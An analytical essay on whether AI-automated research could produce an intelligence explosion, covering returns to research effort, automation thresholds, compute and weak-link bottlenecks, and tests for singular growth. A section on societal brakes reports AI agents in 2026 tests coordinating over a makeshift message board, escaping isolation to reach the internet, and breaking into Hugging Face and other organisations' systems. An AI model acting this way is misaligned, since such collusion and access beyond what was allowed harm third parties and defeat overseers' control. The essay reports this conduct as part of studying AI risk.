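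As with a hyperbola under a ceiling, both camps would be right about this example at different times, though anyone who expected the plateau soon would have been badly wrong. The explosion is faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time, and the last two phases together form an ordinary logistic curve.

The order of the phases depends on which limit comes first. If a low ceiling stopped growth while the loops were still getting shorter, phase 2 would never happen. Ord lists several possible ceilings below the limits of intelligence itself. Even the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing, and even the best neural network may be far from the best possible use of a chip. Training data may also lack the information some skills require. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the best achievable intelligence, and explosions that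 start from different systems could end at different levels.

Growth that doesn't become infinite at a finite date could still be too fast for society to follow. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade's progress would happen every year. Ord stresses this danger. But according to a summary of his interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he thinks AI's self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem does not establish that view, since it also allows enormous growth without a singularity.

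### What measured returns can reveal

Researchers could measure how much faster AI improves as it becomes more capable by estimating an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. In the power law, this elasticity equals the growth exponent p, so a value above 1 would imply singular growth. Ord warns that without strong assumptions about f, no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because whether the curve blows up depends on its whole course. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in this way, growth is super-exponential but never becomes infinite.

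The equations with logarithms show how misleading a single measurement could be. The table gives the elasticity at different sizes.

| Size A | Growth rate kA | Growth rate k(1 + ln A) | Growth rate k(1 + ln A)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Singular? | yes | no | yes |

At size 1, the hyperbola and the double exponential have the same growth rate and the same elasticity. They differ greatly by size 10, so tracking how the elasticity changes, as Ord recommends, helps distinguish them. But a falling elasticity does not rule out singular growth, as the last column shows. Distinguishing the two logarithmic equations at size 1,000 would require measuring the elasticity to within a few hundredths, and measurements of AI capability are far too rough for that.

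If the elasticity stays above some fixed level greater than 1, such as 1.1, at every size from now on, growth will be singular. If it stays at 1 or below, growth can be at most exponential. Neither assumption requires knowing the exact equation, but both extend to sizes that nobody has observed. If loops have a shortest length, the first assumption must fail at some point.

For most practical purposes, however, it is enough to know whether AI will become a thousand times as capable within a few years. That depends only on how capability grows over that range, so measurements near the start can be much more informative. Suppose that capability now grows at 100% a year, compounding continuously. A thousandfold increase then takes 61 years if the elasticity is 0.5 throughout, 6.9 years if it is 1, and 1.9 years if it is 1.5. Even if the elasticity is 1.5 only for the first tenfold increase and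 1 after that, it takes 2.8 years. Ord is therefore right to warn about predicting singular growth, but too pessimistic about predicting large, finite increases like this one.

Such a forecast still needs a reason to expect the same process to continue beyond the measured range. Measurements of the loop can help because they can be made independently of the growth curve. Engineers can estimate how short a training run could become, much as one can count households to find the ceiling for first telephones. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

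With these reports and the gain per loop, one could calculate an upper limit on growth. If a loop takes at least three months and at most doubles capability, then capability can grow no more than 16-fold in a year. If a loop can take as little as one month, the limit is 4,096-fold. The gain per loop is harder to establish, because it may shrink as developers use up the easiest improvements.

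## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Research usually gets harder as a field advances, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working on it, estimated from research spending. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, but by the end it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The paper also found declines in agriculture and drug development.

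AI could offset these diminishing returns if it did the research itself. Each improvement would then add research capacity, and growth would speed up if the added capacity outweighed the greater difficulty of the next one.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones gave diminishing returns their standard mathematical form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In the notation common in work on AI, his equation is

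dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and k is a constant.

The exponent λ determines how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 52% more, for example because some of them unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep the technology growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

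For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The technology then doubles λ/β times whenever the number of researchers doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Kremer's example, in which technology grows by 2% a year while the population grows by 1%, has the same form. Here λ is 1.2 and β is 0.6, so r is 2.

Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays high, as the figures for chips show. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the estimate based on Bloom and colleagues' data is only 0.32, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. Research productivity fell in both cases, so a fall doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

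As long as people do the research, r alone can't produce an explosion, because better technology no longer leads to more people. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains that long-run growth in models of this kind depends on population growth. Saving more, or moving more people into research, mainly raises the level of technology and output. The paper also finds that diminishing returns can cause cycles. When a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas very hard to find, innovation collapses, the stock shrinks, and ideas become easier to find again. Such shrinkage is possible for practical skills that people forget, but less plausible for published discoveries.

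### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1.

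The table compares three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Tenth doubling takes | 3.4 months | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| Thousandfold improvement after | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Millionfold improvement after | 7.2 years | 20 years | 273 years |
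| Later course | infinite at 7.7 years | exponential | ever slower growth, without a ceiling |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times add up to about 7.7 times the first one. Progress slows if r is 0.67, but unlike logistic growth, it never stops.

r determines whether growth is singular, but not how fast it accelerates. Doubling λ and β from the first case, to 1.2 and 0.8, would leave r at 1.5, but the growth rate would rise twice as steeply on a logarithmic scale, and the singularity would come after 4.1 years instead of 7.7.

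Progress can also speed up considerably when r is below 1, because the number of researchers may jump at the moment AI takes over. In the case where r is 0.67, suppose people had been doubling the software's efficiency every year. If AI increases the research workforce tenfold overnight, progress at first becomes four times as fast. It then slows, returning to the old pace only when the software is 100 times as efficient. That takes about three and a half years, compared with six and a half at the old pace.

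The jump could be much larger than tenfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers a company like OpenAI could run. Its computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models produce) per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ, though the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. It assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's systems. The number would also be a poor guide to progress if the additional researchers had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

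Chan and colleagues distinguish software improvements that let a model run on less compute from those that make training more efficient. The first kind fits L = C · A directly, because the same computers can run more researchers. The second kind lets a company train a more capable model with the same computers. Chan and colleagues assume, with some reservations, that doubling training efficiency is also worth doubling the number of researchers. This assumption may understate the feedback if one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't.

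### Estimates for software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast research effort grows. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for several kinds of software. Later work on AI uses its estimates for chess engines and computer vision, which range from 0.83 to 1.3. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) concluded that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put r above 1.

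In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, they measured research effort by the number of people who had published in each field, and progress by the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values well below 1.

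Counting authors of papers is a rough way to measure effort. It leaves out authors in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped improve language models, but this biases r only if the number of authors in those fields grew at a different rate. It also treats a student with one paper the same as a full-time research engineer, and misses people in companies who publish nothing.

The more serious problem is that AI researchers also got far more computing power during the same years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computation than when they use little. Some of the progress attributed to more researchers may therefore have depended on more computers, and r would be lower if the stock of computers stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill also tried a calculation in which computing power makes up two thirds of the research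 input. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then raises the input by only a third of a doubling, which lowers r about threefold, to below 1. If that calculation is right, software improvements alone cannot produce singular growth.

Other omissions lower the estimates of r. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds, so they count less progress than the research effort produced.

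The central estimates suggest that a value above 1 is somewhat more likely than not, provided that computing power doesn't hold research back. But their agreement is only limited evidence, because a small group of people produced most of this work, partly from the same kinds of data. Eth and Davidson, for example, also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data weak and propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

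### From returns to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

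The acceleration comes very late in this calculation. The first 17 months bring 8.5 doublings, which would take only a little over three years at today's pace. But if nothing else intervened, the same equation would reach infinity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues reject that conclusion because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and computing speed is limited.

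The timetable depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own observation that additional researchers duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.6 instead and r stays the same, β is 0.43, and it takes about three years to reach the tenfold pace. But the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in the number of researchers when AI takes over. That jump could make the tenfold pace arrive much sooner.

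It also assumes that r stays constant while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Economists have so far tested such equations mainly on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, so the equations may not hold when millions of researchers join at once.

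### Loops through hardware and the economy

A software loop too weak to produce explosive growth by itself can still be part of a larger process that does. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026; National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper) models several kinds of research together with the economy that pays for them. The paper uses "explosive growth" to mean growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

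Their model has two kinds of loop. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in another. For example, Google uses its AI system AlphaChip to help lay out the chips it runs AI on. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and companies spend some of the extra output on more chips, which take the place of the growing population in Kremer's model. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a January 2026 draft of the paper, illustrates why the economic loop matters. The cost of building a leading AI model had risen about tenfold every two years for six years. If that continued, one model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of the United States' output, which seems unlikely unless AI makes the economy much larger.

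The condition for explosive growth in the January draft is

f(production) + f(software) · r(software) + f(hardware) · r(hardware) + f(general) · r(general)/α > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks AI can do in that kind of work. "General" stands for research that raises the productivity of the whole economy, and α is the share of output that goes to labour, about 0.6.

The left-hand side is the number of further doublings of AI labour that one doubling produces. AI labour here is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. If AI does half of the tasks in software research, doubling AI labour raises research effort in software by half a doubling. If r for software is 1, the software's efficiency also rises by half a doubling, and so does AI labour. Hardware research raises the quality of chips in the same way. AI labour in production and in general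 research raises output, and the economy spends part of the additional output on more chips. The general research term is divided by α because the economy also invests part of the additional output in ordinary machines, which raise output further.

If these contributions add up to more than one doubling, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. For example, 0.5 doublings from software and 0.6 from hardware would be enough together, although with either loop alone, each round would be smaller than the last.

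### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues take r to be 5 for hardware, using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, about 1 for software, and 0.32 for general research. Dividing 0.32 by 0.6 gives general research a weight of 0.53, while production has a weight of 1. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every kind of work, the left-hand side is about 7.5 times that share, so it exceeds 1 once the share passes about 13%.

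| Work in which AI automates the same share of tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Software research and production | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four kinds of work | 13% |

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column in which Davidson and colleagues summarise the NBER paper, repeats the 13% threshold from the January draft. It also repeats that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, so a little more automation separates doubled growth from explosive growth. According to the column, automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. In the draft's estimates, it matters about five times as much as automating a task in production, and about ten times as much as automating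 one in general research.

These weights also help explain a result in the NBER paper that was not in the January abstract. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. With the January estimates, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.03, for a total of about 1.33. Software research alone would be exactly at the threshold of 1, and modest automation elsewhere pushes the economy over it. The total would still exceed 1 if r for software were as low as 0.7.

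But the condition determines only whether growth eventually becomes infinite, not when. Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to get there. The six-year figure comes from the column's "back-of-the-envelope calibration", which leaves out bottlenecks. Better hardware contributes most of the excess over 1, and hardware loops are slow.

### Objections from economists

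A threshold of 13% seems low, and most criticism concerns an assumption that makes it possible. In Davidson and colleagues' basic model, extra AI labour remains useful however much there already is. If AI does a fifth of the tasks, a 32-fold increase in AI labour has the same effect as doubling all labour. Another 32-fold increase has the effect of doubling all labour again, even though people still do the other four fifths of the tasks at their old speed. In practice, tasks often depend on one another. The January draft gives the example of AI that can make unlimited numbers of left shoes but no right ones.

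The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that such weak links restrain explosive growth, because additional AI labour adds less and less as automated tasks become abundant. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, but reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Their reply seems correct, but it means that 13% is no longer enough for explosive growth, which also depends on how fast automation spreads.

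The high weight of hardware research is also open to question, because it is based on half a century in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors. According to the January draft, this shrinking may be approaching physical limits. If r for hardware fell from 5 to 1, the threshold for automation across all four kinds of work would rise from 13% to 28%. Davidson and colleagues suggest reading their condition as the threshold for a temporary super-exponential take-off, which requires the estimates to hold only for a while.

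In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, since machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' table, in which AI has to do practically all software research before the software feedback loop can become explosive by itself. The two papers, both co-written by Korinek, differ more in which kind of automation they emphasize than in substance.

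The estimates of r may also not apply to AI, because they all come from research by people. When a field expands, it may have to hire less able researchers, which lowers the measured returns. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, so r could be higher for AI. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their calculation. But the copies might have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes, which would lower λ.

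Finally, dividing the growth rate of a technology by that of research effort gives r only if both have been growing steadily. If progress is still speeding up, the result is too low, because the technology hasn't yet caught up with the additional researchers. If progress is slowing down, the result is too high. According to the January draft, AI research has grown so fast in recent years that it is impossible to tell how close the field is to steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes among its open problems measuring returns outside steady growth and estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic loops are included.

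## What does not speed up, and what pushes back

High returns to research effort can produce an explosion only if more researchers keep leading to more research. This stops happening when some part of the work stays slow. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for writing code and one for waiting for a test to finish. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes one week and the team completes ten times as many projects in the same time, but no further improvement in coding can raise that number.

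Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the slow step originally takes a share s of the time, and everything else becomes n times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a share s of the work does not speed up, and s is 10%, making the rest 10 times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Making the rest 100 times as fast makes the project 9.2 times as fast. The limit on the project's speedup is 1/s, or 10 times.

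The limit rises if AI takes over part of the slow step too. Halving s from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 10 to 20. If s halves every two years, the limit doubles every two years, so a process can grow exponentially even though it stays limited until s reaches zero.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that fast work cannot make up for the slow step, but a chemist with more time to think may need fewer tests. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages double relative to the price of computers, a firm with a σ of 2 will use four times as many computers per worker, while a firm with a σ of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as many.

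In the standard formula with a constant elasticity, and with computers C and researchers L counting equally,

research input = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much the research input rises if the number of researchers grows and the number of computers does not.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
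| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | none |

The inputs are complements when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, the scarce input eventually limits total research input. This limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, and is already 512 at σ = 0.9. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out unlimited growth in research input, but may still allow a very large increase.

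### Weak links in the economy

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to an economy in which machines take over one task after another. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that automated research could in principle lead to a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. A singularity remained possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

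People who lose one task to machines can move to the tasks that remain, which softens the bottleneck. If machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, ten times as many people can work on each of the others. Output then rises at most tenfold if σ is close to zero, as under Amdahl's law, but up to a hundredfold if σ is 0.5. With s as the share of tasks that only people can do, the general limit is

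(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

If s shrinks by 2% a year and σ is 0.5, the limit rises by about 4% a year. Continued automation then produces steady exponential growth, and the growth rate need not rise until machines can do the last tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest of them limits total output. Using this kind of model to analyse American growth since 1950, they found that machines improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people did. But if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private business productivity would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines.

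Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches a singularity around 2060, when incomes become infinite. The results depend on a measurement they call heroic, in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. They also call the numbers preliminary.

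In this model, weak links therefore delay singular growth but do not prevent it, and much of the disagreement is about how long the delay will last. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from his argument. By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of only 13% in 2040, and predicts at least 30% on the view that automation will come sooner.

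We also can't infer much about AI research from weak links in the whole economy. Nursing and house-building hold back total output, but they are not steps in making the next AI model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress in the narrow ones could accelerate while the economy barely changes.

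For AI research itself, the question is how quickly the tasks that only people can do disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a 1% improvement in the technology shrinks their share by μ%. If these tasks are the only bottleneck, the limit above rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)), where A is the level of the technology. Put into Jones's equation for research, this makes growth singular when

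r · μ/(1 − σ) > 1

With r at 1.5 and σ at 0.5, μ has to be above one third, so each doubling of the technology would have to remove about a fifth of the research tasks that still need people. That doesn't seem far-fetched, but nobody has measured μ, and it could fall once only the hardest tasks are left. The calculation also assumes there are always enough computers.

### Computing power for experiments

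AIs that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. In a software-only explosion, the number of these researchers would soar while the number of computers stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive when growth could still be singular. If σ is above 1, growth is singular if the returns to research effort are above 1. If σ is 1, the fixed number of computers lowers the effective returns, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation with computers making up two thirds of the research input. If σ is below 1, growth can be singular only if ideas become easier to find as the technology advances. But then a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu consider this case implausible.

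One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

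The second estimate also accounts for the growth in model size. It assumes that researchers learn something useful only from experiments nearly as large as the latest model, so it counts how many of those experiments a company can afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which the economic model does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

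Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training. Their second estimate therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they acknowledge that this could make it badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports another estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

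The favourable estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. At an elasticity of 0.89, research input could still grow more than 300-fold under the formula used for the table. So the answer to whether growth would be strictly singular could change, while a large acceleration would still be possible in practice.

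The best reply to the pessimistic version is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that AI might find better ways to do so. But a fixed reduction in experiment size raises the limit only once. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep making useful experiments smaller relative to the models they inform. Better algorithms don't achieve this by themselves if they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

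### Work without a checkable answer

AI systems have learned much of what they know from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts and a program check which ones succeed. Much of AI research allows this too, because a system can change some code and measure whether training became faster. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

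The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that even AI research is harder to check than it seems. A single score, such as a model's error on a test set, is easy to optimise, but a better score does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many scores. Lambert adds that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

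If AI improves only the checkable parts, the others become the bottleneck. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a system. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level, so the system becomes almost twice as efficient. Further improvements to that process would then save almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts and describes them as likely. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

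Lambert's other objections concern how research is organised. One person gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. He argues that letting AI assign the tasks only partly helps, because similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. Company leaders also have to decide which projects get the most expensive computers. He concludes that self-improvement is real but "lossy", and that in retrospect progress will look more linear than exponential.

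Lambert's experience makes the individual losses credible, but he doesn't estimate their total, which determines the shape of the curve. Losses can be large without making progress linear. For software efficiency to rise by the same amount each year while AI does the research, p would have to be zero. With λ at 0.6, this means returns to research effort of about 0.4, far below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Progress might instead look linear on a capability score that rises by the same number of points whenever efficiency doubles, but a straight line on that scale means efficiency is growing exponentially.

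### Training time, chips and electricity

If AI did everything instantly except the training runs, a new leading model could appear about every three months, instead of every one to two years. Anything faster would require shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress. Researchers also need a long time to test whether a new algorithm improves a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

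So far, chips have sped up AI progress more than they have slowed it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data have been scarce since 2024. Over a similar period, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to between a third and a tenth each year. These gains multiply, so if training compute stopped growing, software would have to improve roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as now to keep overall progress at its present pace. The first effect of an AI research boom could therefore be to offset a shortage of chips.

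Electricity could cause such a shortage. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the stock of chips becomes 36 times as large in three years. Even if chips became twice as energy-efficient over those years, they would need 18 times as much electricity. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and AI can do little to speed up pouring concrete or getting permits until robots or faster procedures exist. Computing power is therefore unlikely to keep growing at its recent pace for long. But a slower supply of chips would not stop a software loop that works with the chips already installed. Whether such a loop exists depends on the unresolved question about experiments.

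### Can physical measurements rule out a singularity?

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test based on such limits. Data-centre operators would use records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores to certify that runaway growth, meaning a singularity, cannot happen. They would have to show that the growth exponent p is at most 1 and that the other factors stay bounded.

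Energy use places a physical limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum, so computing could improve greatly before the limit mattered.

Jafari and colleagues write progress as effort multiplied by a factor that may rise with capability. A power cap limits only the effort. If the factor rises with the square of capability, capability still reaches infinity at a finite date, even with constant power. Ruling this out requires assuming a limit on how much capability each unit of computing can yield, and the two camps disagree about that limit.

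The proposed measure of capability has a further problem. It is based on the ratio of a system's error to the lowest achievable error, and this ratio can't fall below 1. If the error starts at four times the minimum, capability can rise by at most 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), however good the system becomes. Infinite capability is thus impossible by definition, whatever the physical conditions. (The definition of a singularity does include a second case, in which capability stays finite but its rate of increase does not.)

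The statistical test is unreliable too. The measured elasticity, which should show whether p is above 1, depends on how one scales the measure of capability, although Jafari and colleagues claim it doesn't. For example, an exponential curve that starts at 1 has an elasticity of 1. Adding 1 to every value doesn't change the underlying growth, but it raises the elasticity at the start to 2, which would count as a warning of singular growth. The framework is useful as a list of quantities to record, but it can't yet be used to rule out runaway growth.

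### When society applies the brakes

The limits described so far would exist even if everyone wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. But a technology's effects can also lead people to slow it down, which is negative feedback on its growth. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

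OpenAI responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, a step it announced on 18 August. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

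A single pause delays a curve without changing its shape. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a complete two-week halt leaves it about 7% lower at any later date than it would have been. With the same halt, a hyperbola due to reach infinity in ten years would reach it two weeks later. The delay may be shorter than the pause, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can keep working on ideas to try afterwards.

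Brakes can change the shape of the curve if they apply again whenever capability grows. If regulators require a one-month safety review after every doubling, the reviews set a minimum loop time, so growth can no longer be singular. But capability could still come close to doubling every month. To slow it further, the reviews would have to get longer as the systems became more capable.

A lasting rule can lower a ceiling if it limits something developers can't replace. A state that stops approving grid connections for data centres limits construction there, but companies may build in another state or generate their own electricity, which takes more time and money. A worldwide limit on electricity for AI would come closer to a real ceiling on computing, although better chips and software could still raise what each unit of electricity achieves. Unlike a physical limit, even a rule meant to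 be permanent can end if voters or governments change their minds.

Pauses by individual companies are weaker still, because their competitors can continue. Chan and colleagues therefore propose preparing ways to verify agreements among several developers to slow down together. They warn against rules that would let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

The timing of negative feedback matters as much as its strength. Developers use new systems internally before anyone else sees them, so outsiders may react late. If a reaction takes a year and efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the systems are about six times as efficient by the time the reaction takes effect. If progress is ten times as fast, they are about 100 million times as efficient. As with Meadows's hotel shower, feedback that arrives too late may not prevent an overshoot.

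However, harm from AI could provoke political restrictions well before AI transforms the economy. Jones points out that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers. Large gains require improving nearly every link in a chain, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. The break-ins of 2026 fit this sequence of harm before economic transformation, but the pauses that followed lasted only weeks in the cases where OpenAI and Anthropic gave a duration, which is too short to change a growth curve that runs over years.

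## Why early data do not reveal the curve

A limit barely affects a technology's data while the technology is still far below it. The logistic growth rate is lower than the exponential rate k only by the fraction A/K, so at 5% of the ceiling a technology with a k of 10% a year still grows at 9.5%. If each yearly figure is off by 2% in a random direction, the growth rate calculated from two neighbouring figures is typically off by almost 3 percentage points, nearly six times the 0.5-point difference between the logistic and exponential rates.

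A longer record averages out some of the noise, but the forecaster doesn't know k in advance, and a small change in k can make one curve look like another. Each curve in this table starts at 1, with k chosen so that it reaches 7 in year 20.

| Curve | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 50 | 2.72 | 7 | 28 | 50 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 2.65 | 7 | 47 | 945 |
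| Exponential | 2.65 | 7 | 49 | 16,807 |
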